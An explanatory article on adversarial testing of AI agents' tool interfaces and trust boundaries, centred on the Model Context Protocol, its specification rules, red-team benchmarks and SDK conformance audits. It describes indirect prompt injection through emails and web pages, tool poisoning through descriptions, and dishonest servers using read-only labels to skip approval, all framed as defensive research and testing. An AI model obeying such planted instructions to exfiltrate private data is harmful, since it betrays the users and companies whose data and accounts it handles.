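# Adversarial testing of the interfaces and environment boundaries of AI agents

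## How agents reach tools, and what a trust boundary is

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop so that the model can request actions in other systems and receive the results. The harness passes text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and enforces any permissions its builders have set. The actions go through tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things like search an inbox or add a calendar event. Adversarial testing of these connections means trying to make an agent follow instructions from someone with no right to give them, or reach files, networks and accounts that should be off limits. Researchers, developers and competition entrants do this by hand or with programs that generate the attacks.

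Suppose a company gives its staff an agent with four tools: mail, a calendar, a web browser and a code executor, which runs programs that the model writes. An employee asks it to find this month's sales figures in the inbox, plot them and send the chart to a colleague. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents do, separates retrieval tools, which fetch data, from action tools. The sales task needs both, as does a lot of useful office work. Much of the risk comes from this combination, because text that comes in through a retrieval tool can change what the agent sends out through an action tool.

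### The tool-calling loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, two guides for developers, describe nearly the same cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a format for the inputs. The request usually also carries a system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deployed the agent.
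2. The model emits a call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For the office assistant this could be a mail search for "sales figures".
3. The harness runs the search. The model itself never runs anything.
4. The harness sends a new request that contains all the earlier material plus the call and its result, here the text of the matching emails.
5. The model emits another call (to the code executor, for the chart) or gives its final answer, which ends the loop.

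Which message a piece of text goes into affects security. According to OpenAI, tool definitions go into the system message, so a tool description written by an outside supplier sits beside the deploying company's standing instructions. In Anthropic's interface, the harness returns tool results in a labelled block inside a user message, so an email from a stranger arrives in the same kind of message as the employee's request.

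Anthropic runs its web search, web fetching and code execution tools on its own servers. The model can do several searches there before anything returns to the customer's program, so a check in the customer's harness can't run between them.

### Why instructions and data run together

By step 4, the model's input is one long sequence of text. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) writes this context as x = S ‖ M ‖ T, where S is the system prompt, M is the agent's stored memory, T is the tool outputs, and ‖ means joining end to end. The context also includes the user's request, which the formula omits. An attacker may be able to write to parts of M and influence parts of T, and joining the text does not stop a sentence in T from reading like an instruction.

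Engineers solved a similar problem in databases. A program that pastes a visitor's input into a database query can end up running that input as a command, a flaw called SQL injection. The fix is to send the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions.

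Developers use special markers to show which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and training is supposed to teach the model that tool results carry no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models track these markers internally. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to identify the source of a text, using identical web text wrapped in different markers so that only the marker could explain a difference. When they then supplied text whose style suggested one source and whose marker gave another, the classifiers mostly followed the style.

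Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have other causes, but in a separate experiment Ye and colleagues rewrote the injected text to keep its argument and remove its imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Ordinary injections failed against most of the models they tried. They suspect that models have memorised familiar attacks rather than learned to track where text comes from. If so, good results on known attacks would be a poor predictor of results on new ones.

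This is why the location of a defence matters. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* distinguishes defences inside the shared context, such as a warning in the system prompt, from enforcement outside it. For example, the office assistant's harness could block mail to addresses outside the company, whatever call the model emits. David C likewise recommends that designers focus mostly on non-model safeguards that limit what the system can do.

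### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into a model's input. In the direct form, the attacker types them to the model. In the indirect form, a third party places them in content that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool result.

The direct form came first. The company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), published that September. Willison had proposed the name "prompt injection" ten days before that publication, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after Riley Goodside posted examples online. Willison compared the attack to SQL injection and hoped for a similar fix, with separate slots for instructions and data. In an April 2023 update to the post, Willison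 wrote that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat. The attacker only has to put text where the victim's assistant will retrieve it, and needs no access to the assistant itself. In the office example, anyone who knows the employee's email address can do this.

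Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection in a tool's description or metadata. The model receives this text at step 1, before it calls any tool, so a poisoned tool can affect the agent even if the agent never uses it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to one widely used tool standard, points out that the description is free text that the standard does not validate. The notes inside a tool's input format can also hold arbitrary text.

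### Hosts, clients and servers

That standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol architecture page describes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user sees. It holds the full conversation, connects to the model and handles permissions, so it acts as the harness. It also creates the clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. Servers offer tools, and there might be one server for mail and another for the calendar. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests the server's list of tools, later sends a call, and gets back a result, which in the simplest case is text. Since the version of 28 July 2026, each request is self-contained, according to a post by the maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that has to keep state between calls can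 return an identifier, which the model passes back as an input.

By design, a server should not see the whole conversation or the other servers. This isolation is limited because the host combines material from all the servers into one context. For example, a calendar server cannot read a mail server's data directly, but text it sends can still influence a model that also has access to mail.

### The boundaries of the office assistant

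Software engineers were using the term "trust boundary" long before AI agents. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines it as a logical line between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Calls that cross the line often need authentication, and data that crosses it may need checking or blocking. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* reports that some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust", so the new edition of a textbook on threat modelling shortens the term. For agents, it helps to think about authority, meaning who is on each side of the boundary and what they are entitled to decide.

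| Boundary | What crosses | Who may control the sending side | Who controls the receiving side |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to model | Requests and pasted text | The employee, an intruder in the employee's account, or the author of a pasted passage | The company, through its system prompt and choice of model |
| Tool description to model | Names, descriptions, input formats | The tool's author, and anyone who can alter the tool later | The company, which chooses the tools |
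| Tool result to model | Emails, invitations, web pages, program output | Anyone who can write to those places, and whoever runs the server | The company, whose harness can label or filter results |
| Harness to server | Calls, their inputs, login credentials | The company's harness, with inputs that the model wrote | The server's operator, often another firm |
| Executor to network | Connections and data from running code | The model, which wrote the code, and indirectly anyone who influenced the model | The company's network rules, and past them the owner of any machine the code can reach |

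The first three rows concern whose instructions the agent should follow. The last row is an environment boundary, which limits what the agent can reach no matter what anyone tells it. Companies usually enforce this boundary with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running code.

The boundary between harness and server depends on where the server runs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that a local server, which the host starts on the same machine, stays inside the host's trust boundary. A remote server is a network service and needs the same authentication as any web application. Tool calls also send data across this boundary. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a system for removing private details from tool calls, classes the link between agent and tool as semi-trusted because the company that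 selects a tool often doesn't operate it. A single request from an employee can set off 5 to 20 calls, each sending some of the employee's information to whoever operates the tool.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts attackers by position into five classes, which map easily onto the office. An outsider with no special access sends the assistant requests like an ordinary user. A content provider writes the email or web page that the assistant reads. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component such as the calendar plugin. An insider can edit the system prompt. The last class is a legitimate service that someone else has taken over, such as a hijacked mail account. These attackers differ greatly in what they can access, so a defence that stops a content provider may not stop an insider.

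The table's five boundaries are a simplification. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) list seven for agents in general, including two that the table leaves out, one between an agent's memory and its future sessions and one between an organisation and its software suppliers. An attack can also cross several boundaries in sequence. For example, a hostile email might lead the model to write code that opens a connection to the outside.

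### What makes a test, and how to score it

An adversarial test has four parts: a stated boundary, an attacker with a stated position, an attempt to cross the boundary, and a rule for deciding whether the attempt worked. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a set of 215 scenarios in simulated business software, includes all four. Its boundary is between tool results and the model. The attacker can write content in the connected services, such as an email body or a note on a customer's record, but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt, the agent's code, the model or the tool formats. A second language model writes the hostile text, and the test program plants it. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary to be sent to the owner of a customer account, and the planted text is meant to redirect it. A language model then decides whether the attack worked by checking the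 log against a written criterion, in this case whether an email went to the attacker's domain.

A verdict rule can be wrong. When the researchers had a different model rejudge 178 of the attempts, it agreed with the first judge 92.1% of the time on whether harm had occurred. A program could detect an email sent to the wrong address by inspecting the final state of the simulated mailbox, without any judgement. Subtler harms, such as a misleading sentence in a summary, are harder to check this way.

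The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured per scenario or per attempt. Across eight models with no added defence, Dingeto and Leeney report success in 32% to 81% of scenarios, but the attacker had up to five attempts at each scenario and partial successes counted. The researchers had also filtered the scenarios beforehand using one of the models, Claude Haiku, so they treat the absolute rates as upper bounds. In a separate comparison, retries alone added 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, so a rate per scenario with retries is not directly comparable to a rate per attempt.

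The companion measure is utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. An office assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility is also zero. An assistant that completes every legitimate task may still follow the instructions in every hostile email it reads. A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence, if the agent tries to carry out the attacker's task but fails.

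Separate averages for attack failure and task success don't show how often both happen in the same run. If the attack fails in 70% of runs and the legitimate task succeeds in 70%, both could happen in anywhere from 40% to 70% of runs, depending on how the failures overlap. Dingeto and Leeney therefore also score the two jointly, counting a run only if the attack failed and the agent completed the user's task, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero.

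### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these boundaries with methods that answer different questions. Reading a specification reveals what a standard requires and what it leaves open, but not how any product behaves. Conformance tests show some of that behaviour by checking actual software against the written rules. Benchmarks run many agents through the same scenarios so that they can be compared, but often use fixed attacks and simulated services. Adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the defence, provide a harder test. Public competitions bring in many such attackers at once, with less control over what they try. Surveys of live servers count weaknesses in systems that people use. An incident report can establish that a boundary was crossed in one case, but gives little evidence of how common such crossings are.

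Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 dealt with hostile content reaching the agent, 8 with the boundary between agent and tool, and only 2 with the supply chain. None of the ten benchmarks among them tested recovery after a successful attack or whether an operator could withdraw an agent's permissions once something had gone wrong.

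## What interface specifications say about trust

Testing a boundary requires a written rule. Without one, a tester and a developer can read the same log and disagree about whether anything went wrong. For MCP, the rules are in a public specification that the maintainers revise every few months. Some rules are precise enough for a program to check, but others depend on words like "trusted" and "appropriately", which the maintainers don't define.

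### Requirements and recommendations

The specification marks the strength of its rules with capitalised keywords, a convention from internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a valid reason, and MAY an option. A product that ignores a SHOULD can still conform to the specification, so a tester who finds this behaviour has found a weakness but not necessarily a violation.

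Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 clauses in a June 2025 version of the specification. Only 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements, while 78 were conditional requirements and 138 were recommendations or options. Yang and colleagues group the conditional requirements with the optional clauses because a developer can avoid them by leaving out the relevant feature. This grouping is a fair measure of a developer's freedom, but a tester with a finished product already knows which features it uses. If the product used all the features covered by conditional requirements, 137 clauses would be binding, or about half.

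The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 text on tools is stricter for servers than for clients. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, and check results before passing them to the model. It also recommends, with a SHOULD, that a human be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require it.

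This protects a well-run server from a badly behaved client better than it protects a user from a hostile server. If someone sets up a calendar server to attack the office assistant, a rule that servers must sanitise their outputs does not help, because the attacker writes the outputs. Checks by the client would help, but a client can skip them and still conform to the specification.

### Hints that a client cannot trust

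One requirement on clients does deal with dishonest servers. It concerns tool annotations, which are labels that a server attaches to its tools to describe how they behave. Four of them are yes-or-no hints, which the maintainers added in the version of 26 March 2025:

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
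| destructiveHint | Changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

By default, a tool with no annotations counts as one that may destroy things and may bring in text from strangers. A server can therefore use annotations only to reduce the client's precautions. An honest calendar server can mark its search tool as read-only so that the employee doesn't see a dialog at every lookup, but a dishonest server can put the same label on a tool that deletes files.

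Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients MUST treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification's text on tools does not define a trusted server. In a Model Context Protocol post about the annotations, the maintainers report that most clients trust any installed server and make no further distinction. For those clients, the rule excludes almost no servers, since someone installed every server they connect to.

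The maintainers had argued over this when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, and asked what a client should do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. They compromised by calling everything a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

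Hosmer's position has little downside in principle, because a client that ignores the hints falls back on the cautious defaults. The maintainers write that, in practice, many servers ship without annotations and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A warning from an untrusted server could still help a user whose client ignores the defaults.

The same Model Context Protocol post distinguishes hints, which inform decisions and should remain useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which the system enforces. If a proposed annotation is only valuable when it is true, the maintainers want it moved to the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. A company that needs to be certain a tool cannot send data out should use network controls or a sandbox. A server's false hint therefore does not show a fault in the client, and tests should examine what the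 client does after receiving it.

Even an accurate hint describes only one tool, and the risk depends on which other tools are in the session. The maintainers borrow Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. One hostile email can lead an agent with all three to read private data and send it away. The office assistant has all three as soon as it can search the inbox and send mail. Researchers have demonstrated the problem by combining a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. No label on the calendar server alone would have revealed it.

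When the maintainers wrote the post, five proposals for further annotations or related features were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. A client could use labels of that kind to mark a session as tainted once the agent has read outside content, then require approval for anything that sends data out. The host would enforce this limit, so it would not depend on the model recognising the attack, but it would still depend on someone labelling the tools honestly.

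### What changed in July 2026

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol changed several of the boundaries that earlier studies had examined. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision removed protocol-level sessions, the opening handshake, and the identifier that tied later requests to a session. A server's list of tools may now depend on the credentials in the request but must not vary between connections. The list may still change over time, and notifying clients of a change is recommended but not required. A server that changes a tool's description without notice after the user has approved the tool therefore breaks no notification requirement.

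The Model Context Protocol's non-binding guidance advises developers to treat the identifiers that now replace sessions, such as a shopping basket number, as names, not proof of permission, and to check the caller's authorization on every call. On a server without authentication, anyone who holds an identifier can use it, so the guidance says identifiers should be hard to guess and should expire. Akamai, a security company that examined the revision before its release, credited it with eliminating session hijacking at the protocol level but warned that application-managed state creates new opportunities for abuse.

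Sampling lets a server ask the client's model to generate text from a prompt the server writes, so the server's operator needs no model account. Servers used to be able to send these requests without a call from the client. Now a server can send one only in reply to a client's call, and the client then repeats the call with the model's answer attached. The maintainers have deprecated sampling, but Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) keeps it in the specification for at least twelve months. During that time, user approval of sampling requests remains a recommendation.

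The Model Context Protocol has also deprecated roots, which clients used to tell servers which directories to work in. According to the proposal to deprecate them, roots were informational and servers did not have to respect them, so they did not enforce an environment boundary. A tester who caught a server reading files outside its roots would have found no violation of the standard. The suggested replacements include passing directories as tool inputs or setting them in the server's configuration. Neither confines a hostile server, which would require operating-system permissions or a sandbox.

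MCP's authorization rules became stricter. MCP uses OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues an access token that the client presents to the MCP server. A client may use several authorization servers, and a malicious one can try to obtain a login code issued by a legitimate one. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to record the expected issuer and compare it, character by character, with any issuer named in the reply. If the reply names no issuer, the client must reject it when the server has advertised that it includes its name in replies, and otherwise proceeds. The protection depends on servers including their names, which is still only recommended, although the maintainers expect to require it. Clients also may no longer reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

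These rules are detailed, but supporting authorization is optional, so a remote server that requires no credentials breaks none of them. It might break the separate requirement that servers implement "proper access controls", but the text on tools does not define "proper", and the operator of a public weather server could reasonably argue that public data needs no controls.

### The authority of tool results

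MCP governs messages between programs. A model's developer decides whether the model should obey the text inside a message, and some developers publish their rules for this. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build on the model, then those of users. Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

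Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains much the same rule. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the business that deploys it and the user. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not follow them as orders. The constitution leaves Claude more room to judge how far to believe a source. For example, Claude may reasonably rely more on the output of a well-established programming tool than on a dubious website.

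These rules are more specific about authority than anything in MCP's text on tools, but delegation makes them hard to test. If the employee writes, "Do what Maria's email asks," the email gains some of the employee's authority. The agent may then probably send Maria the sales chart if the email asks for it, but probably not forward the whole inbox. A fair test needs a user request that could not reasonably authorise the planted action.

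The right level of trust is harder to set for tool descriptions than for tool outputs. OpenAI's interface puts descriptions in the system message, and they legitimately include instructions for using the tool. A rule that gives outputs no authority doesn't determine how much authority a description from an outside supplier should have.

A server either accepts a token issued for someone else or refuses it, and a developer can fix the code. But agents obey planted text only some of the time, so one failure shows a departure from the published rule but is little evidence of how often it happens.

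### Can the protocol do better?

The July 2026 text of the MCP specification includes normative security requirements, such as its rules on tokens and issuers. Mohiuddin is therefore wrong, at least about this version, to assert in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that the specification has none. A more careful criticism is that the requirements don't cover the places where agents are most exposed.

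In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) make that case against the December 2024 version. They object that nobody verifies the capabilities servers declare, that a server's sampling request can reach the model looking like a message from the user, and that the specification doesn't isolate servers from each other, so one server's output can influence calls to another. Their example of a false declaration is slightly wrong, since it shows a server declaring the sampling capability, which clients declare. But the general complaint also applies to the revised version. Servers still describe themselves, and the maintainers warn clients not to rely on a server's name even to tell two servers apart.

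To measure the effect of the design, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now old models. They compared tools connected through MCP with equivalent tools that the program called directly. Attacks succeeded in 52.8% of scenarios with MCP and 26.4% without. The gap was widest for attacks that spread from one server to another, which succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without. The reason for such a large difference is unclear, because direct calls also put every tool's results into one context, where the model would read much the same text.

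Their measurements of isolation are easier to interpret:

| Data flow between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking every flow would stop the office assistant from plotting figures found in the inbox, because the data has to go from the mail server to the code executor. Asking the user may be a good compromise, but the measured success rates assume that users review each request carefully, so people who click "allow" out of habit would get less protection.

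Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to MCP in which outside authorities sign certificates for servers' capabilities and each message carries proof of its origin. The extension reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, but they did not test it against attackers trying to defeat it. They acknowledge that a certificate does not stop a legitimate server from passing on a hostile email.

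In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) ask which of these problems anyone can fix. They start from the MCP Top 10, a list of risks by OWASP, a software security non-profit. For each risk, they first ask whether a unit test, a small automatic check on a piece of code, could prove that a countermeasure works. They also ask whether an attacker could get around the countermeasure without exploiting a bug, and whether the threat lies outside what the server can observe.

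Krakauer and Schaad assign five of the ten risks mainly to the server's developer, including poor handling of tokens and weak authentication. They assign two to a gateway (infrastructure that oversees several servers): missing audit records and unapproved servers. They assign the remaining three to the protocol: tool poisoning, subversion of the agent's intent, and over-sharing of context. For these three, they have low confidence in any countermeasure available today. For example, a filter for hostile instructions can pass a unit test on known patterns and then miss the same instruction in new words, even if the filter has no bug.

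They checked the scheme against one commercial file-transfer server, in a project they took part in. Tests of expired tokens came out as predicted. The team also tried wrapping outside content in unique identifiers to keep data separate from instructions, but this failed because nothing in MCP carries or recognises such markers. One case is weak support for a general scheme, and they measured no bypass rates. A new version of MCP could not solve the three risks on its own, despite the label "protocol". A standard marker of origin would let the host block risky calls, but the model would still read the marked text alongside everything else.

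The maintainers answer demands for stronger rules by saying that MCP cannot enforce consent at the protocol level. The overview of the November 2025 version lists principles such as explicit user approval of sampling requests, but asks implementers to build the consent flows (Model Context Protocol, 2025). This seems right for the protocol itself, since a server cannot see whether the host showed a dialog or whether the employee read it, and a field stating that the user agreed would be another self-declaration. But a tester can watch the host and see whether the dialog appears, so a consent rule could still be a testable requirement on hosts.

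The other defence is compatibility, since, as Yang and colleagues explain, agents differ too much for one strict set of rules. An agent whose tools never change doesn't need notifications about changes, but a universal requirement would force its developer to build them. This justifies attaching conditions to a rule, but the rule could still be strict whenever those conditions hold. The notification rule already applies only to servers that have declared the feature, yet it is still a SHOULD, and official MCP software libraries have followed it unevenly.

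### From published rules to tests

A rule's keyword shows how binding it is, and testability is a separate matter. To become a test, a rule needs a situation that a tester can set up and an outcome that a log or a screen can show. Three of MCP's requirements convert as follows, the token rule coming from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

| Published rule | Testable statement | Observable breach |
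|---|---|---|
| Servers must reject tokens that were not issued for them | Given a valid token issued for the calendar server, the mail server refuses the request | The mail server returns a tool result instead of an authorization error |
| Clients must check the issuer before using a login code | Given a reply that names an unexpected issuer, the client stops | The client sends the code to a token endpoint |
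| Clients must treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted | Given the same tool with and without a read-only label, from a server marked untrusted, the client asks for the same approval | The client skips the approval dialog only when the label is present |

The token and issuer tests need little interpretation. The annotation test takes more work because the published rule concerns how a client regards a label, which nobody can observe directly. The tester can instead compare the client's behaviour across two runs. The tester also has to establish what counts as an untrusted server for the host. If the host has no such category, the tester must first define one, because the standard doesn't, and the developer may dispute that definition.

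For sampling, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also requires that both parties "handle sensitive data appropriately". This is a MUST, but nobody can test it as written because it doesn't specify which data is sensitive or what handling is appropriate. A company could write and test its own rule, such as that payroll records must never appear in an answer to a server's sampling request. If a client failed that test, its developer could still maintain that the product conforms to MCP.

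## Checking implementations against the specification

Few developers write the code that applies MCP's rules. Most add their own tools to an SDK, a software library that implements the protocol. When a message arrives, the SDK decodes it, checks its fields and whether that kind of message is allowed at that point in the exchange, and then passes it to the developer's code. A supplier who builds the office assistant's calendar server this way may write little more than the functions that read and change appointments.

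If an SDK omits a check the specification requires, so does every client and server that relies on it, unless a developer notices and adds the check. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers said their best-supported SDKs were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Automated builds probably account for many of these downloads, but a mistake in one of these libraries still reaches many products.

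A tester could check the rule that a field must hold a number between 0 and 1 by supplying 2 and expecting an error. The tester can send that input to a running program or pass it directly to the part of the SDK that should reject it. This choice greatly affects which faults the tester finds.

### Testing a running program

Web developers were testing running services against published schemas before MCP existed. A schema, often in the OpenAPI format, lists a service's addresses, the inputs each one accepts and the responses to expect. *WuppieFuzz* (2025) describes RESTler, a Microsoft tool that generates requests from the schema and looks for server errors and responses that don't match the schema. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (2021) describes Schemathesis, which also generates randomised inputs from a schema, for single requests and sequences of them.

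The faults a tool finds depend on its rule for judging responses. Most of these tools recognise a fault by status code 500, which signals an internal error, according to *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (2026). This rule misses a service that accepts a bad value without returning that code. *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (2025) describes stricter robustness tests, which deliberately send data that violates the schema and expect a code in the 400s, marking the request as the caller's error. Testers can also look for behaviour that the schema leaves out. An example test in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) calls a method that the schema doesn't list and flags the service if the call succeeds.

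*ToFu* (2026) applies schema-driven testing to agent tools. It generates inputs from the schema that a server already shows the model, including nested fields, and a language model uses the tool's description to suggest starting values. This tests the tool's own code, where many faults occur. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counts 14 issues in which a tool's declared schema did not match its actual inputs. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, examined 221 fixed issues in MCP servers and found that the repairs clustered around start-up, tool execution, tool schemas and documentation. Many of these issues would have occurred even with a perfect SDK.

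MCP has an official conformance suite, which runs SDKs through scenarios such as a login and checks the messages they send. Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of the protocol who works at Anthropic, lists simulated attacks among the suite's uses. An SDK's official tier depends partly on its pass rate. Tier 1 requires 100% and Tier 2 requires 80%, not counting experimental features, pending tests and disputed tests (Model Context Protocol, *SDK Tiers*).

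A pass rate can also hide large differences between an SDK's server and client sides. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* records an August 2026 audit in which the PHP SDK passed all 67 server checks but only 10 of 50 client checks. Nearly all the failures concerned login and authorization, and the SDK's developers had declared them in advance. A company that builds a server with this SDK gets much more assurance from the suite than one that builds a client.

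The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol was the first to tie the test suite to changes in the specification. A proposal that alters observable behaviour can't become final until the suite contains a scenario for it. A file must list every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, with a check for each or a reason for having none. A failed SHOULD produces a warning, and a MAY needs no entry. The process is not retroactive, so older rules may still have no test.

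It also covers only what the other party to a connection could detect. Rules about what a client displays or how it works internally can be excluded as long as a reason is stated. The rule that clients must treat a dishonest server's annotations as untrusted would probably fall into this category.

### Comparing the rules with the SDK's code

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the November 2025 specification with the official Python and TypeScript SDKs, checking two kinds of constraint. Structural constraints come from MCP's machine-readable schema and concern the form of a single message. They cover whether a field is required, its fixed or listed values, and its numeric range, format and length. Behavioural constraints come from the specification's prose and concern who may send what, and when.

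They define the conformance gap of an implementation *I* as

Gap(*I*) = (C_s ∖ V_I) ∪ (C_b ∖ V_I)

Here C_s is the set of structural constraints in the specification, C_b is the set of behavioural constraints, and V_I is the set that the implementation, an SDK, enforces. The gap is every constraint in C_s or C_b that the SDK does not enforce. A structural gap means that the SDK accepts at least one message that the schema rejects. A behavioural gap means that it permits a forbidden sequence of events, even if each message in the sequence is valid by itself.

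Applied literally, the formula would count rules that an SDK cannot enforce as gaps in the SDK. For example, no library can guarantee that an application treats a label as untrusted. Sun and colleagues therefore limit C_b to applicable mandatory rules and check that the SDK was responsible for a rule before they report a gap.

#### A number that should be between 0 and 1

Each structural constraint is a tuple c = (t, ℓ, κ, e), where t is the type of message, ℓ is the location in the message, κ is the kind of constraint and e is the expected value. In the published example, a server sends a sampling request to the client's model. The request can include a costPriority field, which indicates how much cost should matter in the choice of model, and the schema limits this field to values from 0 to 1. Here t is the sampling request, ℓ is the costPriority field, κ is "range" and e is [0, 1].

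MCPGuard finds the definition of the same field in the Python SDK, which lets the field be empty or hold any decimal number, with no lower or upper bound. MCPGuard records a mismatch, then tests it by passing 1001.0 to the real SDK, which accepts the value. A check on types alone would not catch this, because the value has the right type.

The consequences depend on the host. If a host multiplied each priority by a score for each available model, a value of 1001 could outweigh every other consideration, and the server would in effect choose the cheapest model. A host that ignored the field would be unaffected. This is a minor breach of the specification, in a feature that the maintainers have since deprecated. The TypeScript SDK enforces the bound.

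#### Rules written in prose

Behavioural rules are harder to check because the relevant code may be spread over several functions. MCPGuard searches the SDK for functions that contain a rule's technical terms and collects up to 4,000 characters of complete functions. It then asks a language model, GPT-5.5, three times whether this code omits the rule, and keeps the candidate gap if most answers are yes. If the search finds no relevant function, MCPGuard skips the rule and does not count it as a gap.

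A server can ask the user for information during a task, either through a form or by sending the user to a web address. A client may support only forms, in which case the server must not send it a web address. The function that MCPGuard found checks whether the client supports such requests, but not which mode it supports.

MCPGuard counts a mismatch or a problem flagged by a model as a finding only if it passes a confirmation step. For structural candidates, MCPGuard feeds an invalid value to the SDK's real validator. For behavioural ones, it reads the complete function and the surrounding code and, where possible, runs a short exchange between a client and a server. In one case, the code seemed to accept requests before the opening handshake, but when MCPGuard ran the exchange, an outer layer of the SDK rejected the request.

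This step removed most of the problems the language model had flagged. It confirmed 27 of 44 structural candidates but only 5 of 39 behavioural ones. By this standard, about seven in eight of the model's verdicts were wrong, which is a good reason to be careful with any audit that relies only on a model's judgement of code extracts.

The confirmed findings were mostly about formats:

| What the SDK fails to enforce | Python | TypeScript |
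|---|---|---|
| Presence of a required field | 1 | 2 |
| Numeric range | 3 | 0 |
| Format of a web address or other identifier | 3 | 12 |
| Format of a template for such identifiers | 2 | 2 |
| Encoding of binary data | 2 | 0 |
| Mandatory check before an action | 1 | 1 |
| Limits of a declared capability | 1 | 1 |
| Mandatory authorization rule | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **19** |

The two SDKs share seven of these gaps. Many of the differences between them come from the general-purpose validation libraries they use. The Python SDK uses a URL field type in places where the TypeScript SDK accepts any string, and the TypeScript SDK enforces numeric bounds that the Python SDK omits. In one pattern, the SDK supplies a default when a required field is missing, so the developer's code receives a complete object with no sign that the sender violated the specification.

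The SDKs' developers reproduced and confirmed the findings. The totals are probably too low, because MCPGuard found no relevant code for 28% of the 485 behavioural rules in Python and 30% in TypeScript. But the number of gaps is a poor measure of danger, since one missing authorization check could matter more than a dozen unchecked web addresses. Outsiders can't yet judge the severity because Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until developers have fixed the problems.

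#### Why the official suite found none of them

The same SDK versions passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite for each language. They also passed every required check in a suite by another company, Yaw Labs. Neither suite exposed any of the 32 findings.

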